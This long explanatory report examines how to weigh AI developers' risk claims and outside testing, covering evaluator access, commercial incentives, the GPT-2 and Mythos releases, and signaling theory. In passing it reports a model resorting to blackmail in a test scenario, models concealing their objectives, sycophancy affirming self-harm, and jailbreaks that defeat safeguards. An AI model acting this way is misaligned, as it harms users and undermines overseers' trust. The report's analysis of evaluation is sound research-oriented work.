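# What Outside Testing of AI Models Shows About Developers' Risk Claims

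## Risk claims and the people who test them

A risk claim is a developer's public statement about how dangerous or safe its AI model is. Developers make these claims in launch announcements and system cards, the long technical documents that accompany a new model. They also increasingly ask outside testers to examine the model, often before release, and publish some of the findings.

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws as the main reason. Anthropic's release policy did not require it to hold the model back. The company let a limited set of partner organisations use the model for defensive security work. It also gave the model to outside groups, including government bodies, to test for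 dangers such as cyberattack, loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction. This report examines what the public has learned from those tests.

People keep asking whether developers' risk claims are warnings or marketing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, from more than two dozen sources, that staff at the two companies doubted whether their newest models could ever be sold safely. A day later, 刘 (2026) raised the question in *模型太强而不敢发布”？* and noted that part of the public saw such claims as a familiar kind of boasting. In December, ABC News reported in *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) that unreleased models from both companies had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics used to encrypt information online.

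### Claims of danger and claims of safety

A risk claim can be a claim of danger, that the model can or would do something seriously harmful, or a claim of safety, that it cannot or would not. Companies usually make both at once. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and a page later concludes that catastrophic risks remain low. It also calls the model the best-aligned it has trained, meaning the one that most reliably behaves as its developer intends, but adds that rare lapses by such a capable model "can be very concerning".

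One working attack is enough to show that a model can write one, but a claim that a model is safe covers everything it might do in anyone's hands, so no single test can establish it. Scientists from 13 countries agreed in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. As an example, they cite OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025, which reportedly missed how heavily its GPT-4o model flattered users, to the point of affirming self-harm in some cases.

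Several developers now say their tests "no longer rule out" a high risk of biological misuse. That can be true either because the model is dangerous or because the tests are too weak to tell, so the statement alone doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

### Ability, tendency and harm

News reports about dangerous models often conflate three claims: that the model can do something harmful, that it tends to do it, and that harm in the world is likely. Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

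*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing separately for whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it has the propensity to use them harmfully. It lists nine such capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-replication. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. This is a reasonable rule for a company deciding whether to release a model. But because the rule assumes a harmful tendency in the model or its user, calling a model "highly dangerous" in this sense does not predict that it will cause harm.

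Ability also differs from tendency in that more of it is never worse. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance that a system succeeds at a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is its ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that a tendency needs two such curves multiplied together, one rising and one falling, because a system can have too much of a tendency or too little. Suppose a model that prefers red has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight bias is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can be far more biased and still choose correctly.

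The researchers then shifted the tendencies of six families of language models in one direction or the other, and found that ability and tendency together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The tendencies were mild (colour preference, appetite for risk, introversion, answering beyond one's knowledge), so the result supports measuring ability and tendency separately but is not evidence of how strong a dangerous tendency is in any model.

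Tendency depends on circumstances, too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) focuses on whether a system tends to act in a certain way in the conditions where it is actually used. The less a company knows about those conditions, the more its evaluation has to rely on what the system is able to do. When the concern is misuse, the bad intention comes from a person, and the only question about the model's tendency is whether it complies.

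A model's capability leads to added harm only if someone has a motive, the model reaches the target, the defences fail, and the damage exceeds what the attacker could have done without the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the significance of a capability test depends on whether the tested ability carries over to the tools, permissions and surroundings that a real route to harm would involve. The nearest thing to a direct test is an uplift study, which measures how much better people with the AI system do at a task, such as planning an attack, than people without it. There is less evidence about dangers that may come with future abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes that evidence as coming from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

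Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview's skills could speed up attacks if the model were broadly available. Less than three months later, the company put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Safeguards can lower the chance of harm without changing the model's underlying ability, so the release doesn't show that the original warning was empty. It also doesn't show that the safeguards were good enough.

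### Who does the testing

External testers are people or organisations outside the developer who test its model. Some explore whatever they think is worth exploring. Others judge whether the model is fit to deploy, and Shevlane and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for this work.

Rival developers have the skills and computing power to test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts the exercise among the promising developments in the field. A developer that tests a competitor's model gets a close look at it and some credit for public spirit. It also knows that a harsh report may bring a harsh one in return, and that confirming the model is alarmingly powerful gives the competitor free advertising.

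Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Testing gives an institute early warning on matters of national security and helps justify its budget. The institute could lose credibility if it reassures the public about a model that later does damage, and it can lose access wherever testing is voluntary. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a voluntary American scheme for testing models' hacking skills.

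Non-profit evaluators depend on their reputation for independent judgement. METR, which studies what AI systems can do without human help, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. A group like this can lose its access if it offends a developer. A paid contractor, such as the security firm Irregular, has the same worry and also wants the next contract, though a reputation for flattering results would eventually drive away other clients.

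Academic and other subject experts usually have their main career elsewhere. Anthropic used experts to red-team Mythos Preview for biological risk, meaning that they deliberately tried to draw out harmful behaviour. Such experts risk their professional reputations and may gain a publication or early knowledge of the technology. But their knowledge of the testing may be limited. A virologist can judge whether an answer about viruses is correct without knowing what else the company tested.

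Partner companies use the model in their own work, and what they report back serves as evidence mostly as a by-product. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for cyber defence. Its launch partners include Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Participants get a head start on repairing their own software, and Anthropic is providing up to $100 million in usage credits across the programme. They could lose that head start, and they have little wish to publicise flaws in their own products. The categories overlap, since Google is a Glasswing partner, sells access to Mythos Preview through its cloud service, and builds competing models.

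Developers set most of the terms on which these people work. For example, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

### What testers get to see

Testers with different levels of access to the same model can see quite different things. At the lowest level, a tester uses the model as a customer does, typing requests and reading the answers. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had no more access than this in January 2026. Customer-level access is adequate for learning how the product behaves with its safeguards on, but poor for learning what the model is capable of, because a model that declines to write an attack may be unwilling or unable, and the refusals can look alike from outside.

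Developers call a version of a model with the safeguards removed a "helpful-only" model, and Anthropic used one in some of its own assessments of Mythos Preview. Testing a helpful-only model gives a better measure of what the model can do, but shows very little about what the public product will do. A report that a model "gave instructions" for something terrible is therefore much weaker evidence of likely harm if the model was helpful-only.

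Some testers can inspect the numbers that make up a model's network and the patterns of activity inside it as it produces an answer. They may also retrain the model on their own material to see whether it has hidden skills. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that such methods can uncover dangerous abilities that questioning alone misses. These methods can also let a careless or dishonest tester work out how the model is built, which is one reason developers rarely allow them.

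The remaining kind of access is to the company's training records, internal test results, incident logs and staff. A tester who wants to know whether the developer ran ten tests and published the best four has to consult these sources, but in practice few do. When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the deeper access that developers had allowed, they knew of only one staff interview.

The technical labels for these levels are less helpful than they seem because researchers use them differently. Charnock and colleagues classify access to helpful-only models as "black-box", the shallowest kind, while Brundage and colleagues put it in a separate class called "outside-the-box". Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "black-box testing" in a published report whether the safeguards were on.

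Testers also need enough time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. In 2025, AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How far a result should move a reader

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The rule for using it is short:

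posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds someone gave the claim before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. If the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds should stay the same.

Suppose a garage that sells brakes tells a driver that the car's brakes are worn out. One car in five of that age has worn brakes, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The garage reports wear on 95% of the cars that have it and 50% of the cars that don't, so its report multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.50, or 1.9. The odds rise to 1.9 to 4, a probability of about 32%. The driver then visits an inspection station that does no repairs and that reports wear on 90% of cars with worn brakes and 5% of cars with sound ones. If the station also finds wear, its report multiplies the odds by 18, which brings them to 34.2 to 4, a probability of nearly 90%.

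Most of that change came from the station's verdict, although the garage's verdict was identical. The second multiplication is valid only if the station measured the brakes itself, because an inspector who copied the garage's invoice would add no new evidence.

A tester's report works the same way, except that the ratio differs for each statement the report might support. Suppose an external tester gets a model to break into a well-defended test network. This would hardly ever happen if the model lacked the ability, so the ratio for the statement about ability is enormous. To find the ratio for the statement that releasing the model would probably cause serious harm, we compare a world where attackers do great damage with it to a world where the model is just as able but safeguards hold and defenders repair their software in time. The tester breaks into the network in both worlds. For someone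 who already accepts that the model has the ability, the ratio is therefore close to 1, and the headline "testers confirm danger" should barely change their estimate of harm.

A developer's announcement that its model is dangerous is weaker evidence the more often the company would say the same about a model that was not dangerous. How often it would do so depends on what it gains from the announcement.

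## Why developers may overstate or understate danger

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its evidence that the model was dangerous was also evidence that the model was capable. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Mythos had found a flaw that everyone had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, and another in the video software FFmpeg that 5 million automated tests had failed to catch. It also reported that Mythos scored 93.9% on a well-known programming test, compared with 80.8% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The same announcement could impress both a bank that wants software written and an official who fears hackers.

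### Danger as advertising

The website The State of AI argues that warnings can serve as marketing because "danger is a power claim". Buyers who hear that a product could be catastrophic learn that its makers think it is extremely powerful. The site's main example is the one-sentence 2023 statement in which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Taken as marketing, the site argues, this was "one of the sharpest positioning moves the technology industry has ever made".

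Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, described a related idea in his essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts sellers' inflated claims about a technology and treats them as a cause for worry. Doug Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, the belief that Meta has built something close to a mind-control ray for advertising. A critic who warns the public about this is repeating what Meta would like its investors to think. Vice applied the idea to talk of AI firing nuclear weapons or turning everyone into paperclips, remarking that "that's what people tell you when they're selling something".

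Vinsel's essay largely criticized academics and journalists, but AI companies write the alarming material themselves. The idea of criti-hype explains how a warning could help sell a product, but someone has to examine a particular product to show that it is weaker than its maker claims.

Critics of the Mythos announcement included Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time sceptic. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, also worried that such announcements can look like "a strange new form of marketing hype", so he asked people who work in security for their views. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called Anthropic's programme for repairing software with the model "a big deal, and really necessary". Cisco's security chief agreed, but Cisco was a partner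 in the programme, so Stamos's opinion is more useful. It supports a claim about what the model can do and how soon others will be able to do the same, but it isn't evidence of how much damage a general release would have caused.

In September 2026, Uljan Sharka accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). Sharka runs Domyn, the company that the EU chose to build an open-source European model. He argued that AI progress has flattened out, that the laboratories train the frightening behaviour into their models, and that the talk of doom props up their valuations before they sell shares to the public. "This is a big lie that is driving an unreasonable conversation," he said. He also said he was comfortable seeing the word "lying" in print.

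Sharka sells a competing product, so anyone who discounts the companies' warnings because of their financial interest has to discount his accusation too. His claim of a plateau also fits badly with a year in which models found flaws that experts had missed for decades. OpenAI and Anthropic answer that their fears come from private tests on models he has never seen. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it, and a company that was exaggerating would give the same answer.

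### Sincere belief and commercial benefit

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the story that companies play up AI's dangers as marketing is plainly false. First, he says people with no stake in the companies are just as worried as people inside them. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. Second, company leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the risk of destructive superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in technology. Third, Alexander thinks such a plot would be incredibly dumb.

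Several people have also risked or given up money to say such things. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares.

This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence about the danger of any particular product, because the fear is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him publicly: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within a decade while calling the risk from current models low.

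A developer can be sincere about risk and still benefit commercially from what it says. A baker may honestly believe that wholemeal bread is good for people and also make more money by telling them so. His profit is a reason to look for other evidence about the bread, but it isn't evidence that the bread is unhealthy.

A developer's warnings about danger can help it hire, but the people they attract can become its most damaging critics. The State of AI, in a piece on Coxon's departure, notes that Anthropic's safety reputation drew him to the company earlier that year. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A reputation for taking danger seriously attracts people who take it seriously themselves, and some of them will quit and criticize their employer publicly if they decide that it doesn't.

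### Rules that burden competitors

Alexander calls regulatory capture the most popular of the cynical stories. If the public believes that advanced AI is too dangerous for ordinary companies, governments may restrict it to a few large ones. The simplest mechanism is a fixed cost, such as a law that made every developer spend $20 million a year on testing. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but half of revenue for a start-up with $40 million.

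ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to want to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had been asking for regulation for several years. The wider argument over who should hold the strongest models also divides along commercial lines. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a contest in Washington over whether to make powerful AI safe by spreading it or by containing it. Containment suits companies that keep their models closed, while companies like Sharka's benefit from spreading it.

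The companies' lobbying only partly fits the regulatory capture argument. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of broken or doubtful promises compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, accuses Anthropic of calling for governments to create testing and auditing regimes while lobbying against the testing and auditing that California proposed. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out rivals would have welcomed California's proposal. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, suggests that the company wants rules it already finds acceptable, since it opposed California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, then endorsed the much weaker SB 53, and has since promoted a federal bill of its own.

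That is plausible, but a company that honestly preferred moderate rules would behave the same way. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens Anthropic far more than a start-up. Anthropic also told investors that the rules it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors". The evidence for capture is mixed at best. Even strong evidence would only show why a company might welcome public fear, and that fear could still be justified.

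A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that is already happening. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that existential risk was again crowding out other dangers, including the military use of AI systems that "are already used to kill people". NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a similar complaint Vinsel made in 2024, that scholars chase emerging technologies hardly anyone uses yet and neglect the ones causing injury now. This is a fair objection to where people direct their attention, but the present harms and the risk of extinction can both be real.

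### The staged release of GPT-2

Such suspicion goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short opening with several paragraphs of plausible news or fiction. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It first released a version about a twelfth of the size, followed by larger ones in May and August. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), came out in November.

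In the meantime, OpenAI let outside researchers study the larger versions. Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues (2019) reported the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. A team at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full version averaged 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the next size down, at 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda for their own ideologies. Groups at the University of Texas and the University of Oregon studied how to detect the model's output and what biases it had. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

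OpenAI seems to have been right about the type of danger and wrong, or at least early, about which model would bring it. The harm it described arrived later, with better models, and Anthropic's 2026 prospectus lists phishing among the ways that people misuse AI. Many people have nevertheless concluded that the warning was hype. OpenAI did get a lot of publicity from it, and in July 2019 the company got $1 billion from Microsoft.

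The quiet nine months are also a poor test of the original fear, since the public couldn't get the full model from OpenAI for most of that time. If a company withholds something and no harm follows, the precaution may have worked or there may have been nothing to prevent. The Middlebury result confirmed that the model could serve extremists, but not that any extremist wanted it. Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI then, and by Alexander's account he constantly insisted that its work was too dangerous to release. He brought that habit to Anthropic, which makes his warnings about Mythos look more sincere but, because he warns so often, rather less informative.

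### The costs that followed in 2026

A company that withholds a model gives up the sales it would have made. Anthropic gave up only some of those sales with Mythos Preview, because selected organisations had access and a model of the same class went on general sale in June. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much money it gave up. A company short of computing power would lose less by withholding a model, since it could use the same chips to serve its other customers.

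In June the government intervened on a scale no developer had yet faced. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic announced on June 12 that it had received an export control directive ordering it to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 had the same underlying abilities with fewer safeguards. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Anthropic suspended the models for all users because the ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own foreign staff.

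The administration justified the order by saying that hostile actors might "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring the safeguards against malicious use. Anthropic had said that those safeguards made Fable fit for general sale, so the government was rejecting a claim of safety. Anthropic's earlier account of what Mythos could do may have made officials more nervous, and it is hard to believe that it played no part, but there is no public evidence that it caused the order. If it had, this would be the clearest example so far of a developer being harmed by its own claim of danger.

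Politics is another possible cause. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. During the June shutdown Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, boasted that the Pentagon had already thrown Anthropic out. Fortune (2026) reported the Pentagon's statement that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude since the dispute began. Anthropic lost that business because it refused certain uses, not because it warned that a model was dangerous.

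In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on July 1 both models became fully available. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to future models and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and calls the result a licensing system in practice. Any developer now has to consider that officials may stop a launch, whatever the developer has said about the model.

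The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in the summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It is using its power to police unfair or deceptive practices, which seems a greater legal risk for a company that overstates its safeguards than for one that exaggerates its model's dangers. A subpoena is only a demand for information, and the FTC has not shown that either company deceived anyone.

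### Reasons to play danger down

A claim of safety has commercial value. It reassures a hospital or bank choosing a supplier, weakens the case for new laws, and lets a company launch on time. It also appeals to investors. Axios' *AI+* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic in September as trying to persuade Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk.

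Disclosing troubling test results can bring a developer bad publicity and closer regulatory scrutiny, which it could avoid by running fewer tests or publishing fewer results. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model had resorted to blackmail in an artificial scenario, and the story was reported worldwide. Fortune (2025) said the reaction would probably make other companies less forthcoming about their own models. In October 2026 Anthropic complained to investors that regulators had used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny of it "compared to less transparent competitors".

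A company can also hurt itself by understating danger. If a model it called safe does serious damage, the company faces lawsuits and people stop trusting its assurances. But those consequences come later, if at all, while the company benefits from sales right away.

Companies in similar positions have recently chosen opposite messages. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some model work after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares. By early September, OpenAI was planning a broad release of Astra, with its strongest hacking abilities initially limited to trusted testers. OpenAI's pause could reflect prudence or a display of power, and Anthropic's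 confidence could reflect good engineering or salesmanship. The planned share sales are consistent with all four explanations, so they don't show which are right.

### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company must file in the United States before first selling shares to the public. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) compared the length of that section with those of other technology companies and reported 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta.

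Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models had got better at concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also said that its stance on danger might hurt its business, for example if the Pentagon dispute led customers to delay or abandon purchases. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, adds that the company saw a risk of investigations or selective enforcement because of its public positions, and that it listed the FTC inquiry and a possible return of the export controls among its risks.

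The State of AI argues that a warning in a prospectus deserves more weight than one in an essay. It says existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" until the company had to put it in a legal document. The argument has some merit, because American securities law lets investors sue if a registration document contains a false statement or omits an important fact.

However, liability mostly encourages companies to disclose too many risks rather than too few. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk that later materialises, but there is little legal danger in listing risks that never do, so lawyers list everything. Anthropic's sentence about existential risk begins "Concerns have been raised", both inside the company and elsewhere. That is true whether or not the concerns are justified, so legal liability is no assurance that they are.

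Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, drew the opposite conclusion from the same pages. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he judged that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", along with its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal business. Journalists had presented the document as the most alarming of its kind ever written. Both reactions make sense, because the prospectus is extreme compared with those of other companies but milder than what Amodei has said elsewhere, such as his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Anthropic was addressing investors, which gave it reasons to mention the danger but not dwell on it.

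### Whether warnings sell

Nobody in this dispute has measured well whether warnings raise sales, valuations or the public's estimate of what a model can do, though both sides are confident. Critics explain how warnings could have these effects and point to suggestive timing. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May. But the announcement included both a warning and a demonstration of skill, and investors might have paid the same for the skill alone. The same problem applies to Microsoft's investment after GPT-2.

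To separate the effect of a warning from that of a model's test results, researchers could show several hundred corporate buyers the same results, add a warning of danger for a random half, and ask everyone how capable they think the model is and what they would pay for it. Once a developer's shares trade daily, analysts could also look at price movements after warnings that came with no new product. Either study might find that warnings put customers off. Before the prospectus came out, Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that it would describe public fear of AI as a key risk to the business, which suggests that the company does not see this fear as good advertising.

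### What the announcement alone is worth

Even without those measurements, it is possible to see how the incentives affect the likelihood ratio. Take the statement "releasing this model to everyone would cause serious harm". The ratio for an announcement of danger is

P(announcement | harm would follow) / P(announcement | harm would not follow)

Reasons to overstate danger lead companies with harmless models to sound the alarm, which makes the bottom number larger. Some companies with harmful models keep quiet because they have reasons to understate it, which makes the top number smaller. The two motives pull a company's statements in opposite directions, but both push the ratio down towards 1, so each makes a warning weaker evidence of danger.

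To take invented figures, suppose companies would announce danger for 80% of the models whose release would cause serious harm, and stay silent about the rest for fear of regulators or customers. Suppose they would also announce it for 60% of the models whose release would not. An announcement is then about 1.33 times as likely (0.80 / 0.60) when release would cause serious harm as when it would not. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of serious harm should raise that to 25% after hearing the announcement.

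Suppose 15 points of the 60% are deliberate exaggeration and 45 are honest caution from companies that couldn't rule out a danger and said so. If the exaggeration stopped, the ratio would rise to 0.80 / 0.45, or about 1.78, and the reader's estimate would end up at 31%. Most of the public argument is about whether AI executives are lying, but ending the deliberate exaggeration would change the estimate by only about six percentage points in this example. Warnings from honest companies that worry a great deal are nearly as hard to learn from as warnings from dishonest ones.

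The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Companies say their safeguards are strong whether the safeguards are strong or about to be broken, so the claim alone should reassure people very little.

These figures concern a bare announcement and a statement about harm. Anthropic's report of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD is much stronger evidence of ability, because OpenBSD's programmers can check the code, and a company that made up such a flaw would soon be caught. An invitation to outside testers might also be stronger evidence than an announcement, if a bluffing company would be afraid to make one.

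## When an invitation to test is informative

An invitation to outside testers is evidence of honesty only if a bluffing developer would find it harder to make than an honest one would. Economists worked out most of this reasoning between 1973 and 1982 while thinking about job applicants, shopkeepers and advisers, and it applies fairly well to AI developers.

### Signals a bluffer can't afford

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who can't tell how productive applicants will be before hiring them. Some are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. Anyone can get education, which in this example doesn't make them more productive. An amount y of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2, counting effort and time as well as money.

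Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant gets 1 without studying or 2 − y* after studying, and so won't study if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant gets 1 or 2 − y*/2, and will study if y* is below 2. If y* is between 1 and 2, then, only the more productive applicants study. At 1.5, studying would leave a less productive applicant with 0.5 instead of 1, but it leaves a more productive applicant with 1.25. The employer's belief that educated people are more productive is then always correct, even though their education taught them nothing useful.

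Spence's critical assumption is that better applicants can acquire the signal more easily. If it were equally hard for everyone, all applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Similarly, a developer that spends $10 million on outside testing shows little more than that it can afford to, unless a bluffing developer would also have had reason to fear what the testers might find.

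Even with the right difference in costs, a signal can stop working if the requirement is too low. Say half the applicants are of each type, and the employer pays 1.5 to people with 0.4 of education and 1 to people without it. A less productive applicant nets 1.1 after the cost of studying, more than the 1 from not studying, so everybody studies and the employer can't tell the two types apart. Outside testing could stop being informative for the same reason. Once every large developer lists external testers in its launch documents, leaving them out looks bad, so all the developers pay for testing that no longer distinguishes any of them.

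*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI companies can show good intentions, treats this kind of drift as a general problem, since the meaning of a signal can shift as people respond to bad incentives. It also discusses how hard a signal is to fake, meaning to send without doing what it stands for. "Independently tested" is easy to fake in this sense because it applies equally to a month of testing with full access and an afternoon of typing questions.

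Spence also pointed out that signaling works only if a signal of the right size exists. If education came only in lumps of one and three units, one unit wouldn't deter the less productive applicants, and three would be too much for the more productive ones to bother with. Similarly, an informative invitation to test has to fall between two extremes. A bluffing developer would offer a few days of ordinary customer access because it would lose little by doing so, and an honest developer would refuse to give a competitor a copy of the whole model because the risk is too great.

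His applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for telling the truth. AI developers launch models several times a year, so if testers catch a developer exaggerating, the public also trusts its next claim less. This makes a developer's invitation more informative than it would be if the developer launched only one model.

### Talk that costs nothing

An announcement with no testing behind it is what economists call cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much cheap talk can convey when a well-informed sender wants to influence the decision of a receiver who understands the sender's motives. In their model, the sender never does better than reporting a range that contains the truth.

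Suppose a model's danger lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants its level of precaution to match the danger. The developer wants it 0.1 higher, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its rivals more. The public then can't rely on the developer to report the exact danger. A developer whose model is at 0.5 would say 0.6, the public would learn to subtract 0.1, and the developer would then say 0.7.

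Vague reports can still be credible. If the developer can say only "low" or "high", with the boundary at 0.3, the public sets precaution at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 wants precaution of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to prefer either word. A developer below the boundary gets closer to what it wants by saying "low", and one above it by saying "high", so nobody gains by lying. However, "high" covers 70% of all models.

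If the developer's bias is b, the boundary is at 0.5 − 2b. Once b reaches 0.25, the boundary is at zero, so the developer always says "high" and the public learns nothing from it. Crawford and Sobel found more generally that talk is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. A warning from a developer whose interests are close to the public's can therefore be informative even without testing. But outsiders don't know how large a developer's bias is, or even whether it is towards more alarm or less.

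### When silence is bad news

The invitation matters because testers can check some of what the developer says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory of direct communication into cheap talk and "verifiable disclosure", where people can withhold information but can't lie. The theory of verifiable disclosure leads to a surprisingly optimistic conclusion.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and won't lie, because buyers can count them afterwards. If the seller says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.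 The seller expects buyers to reason this way, and so states the true number.

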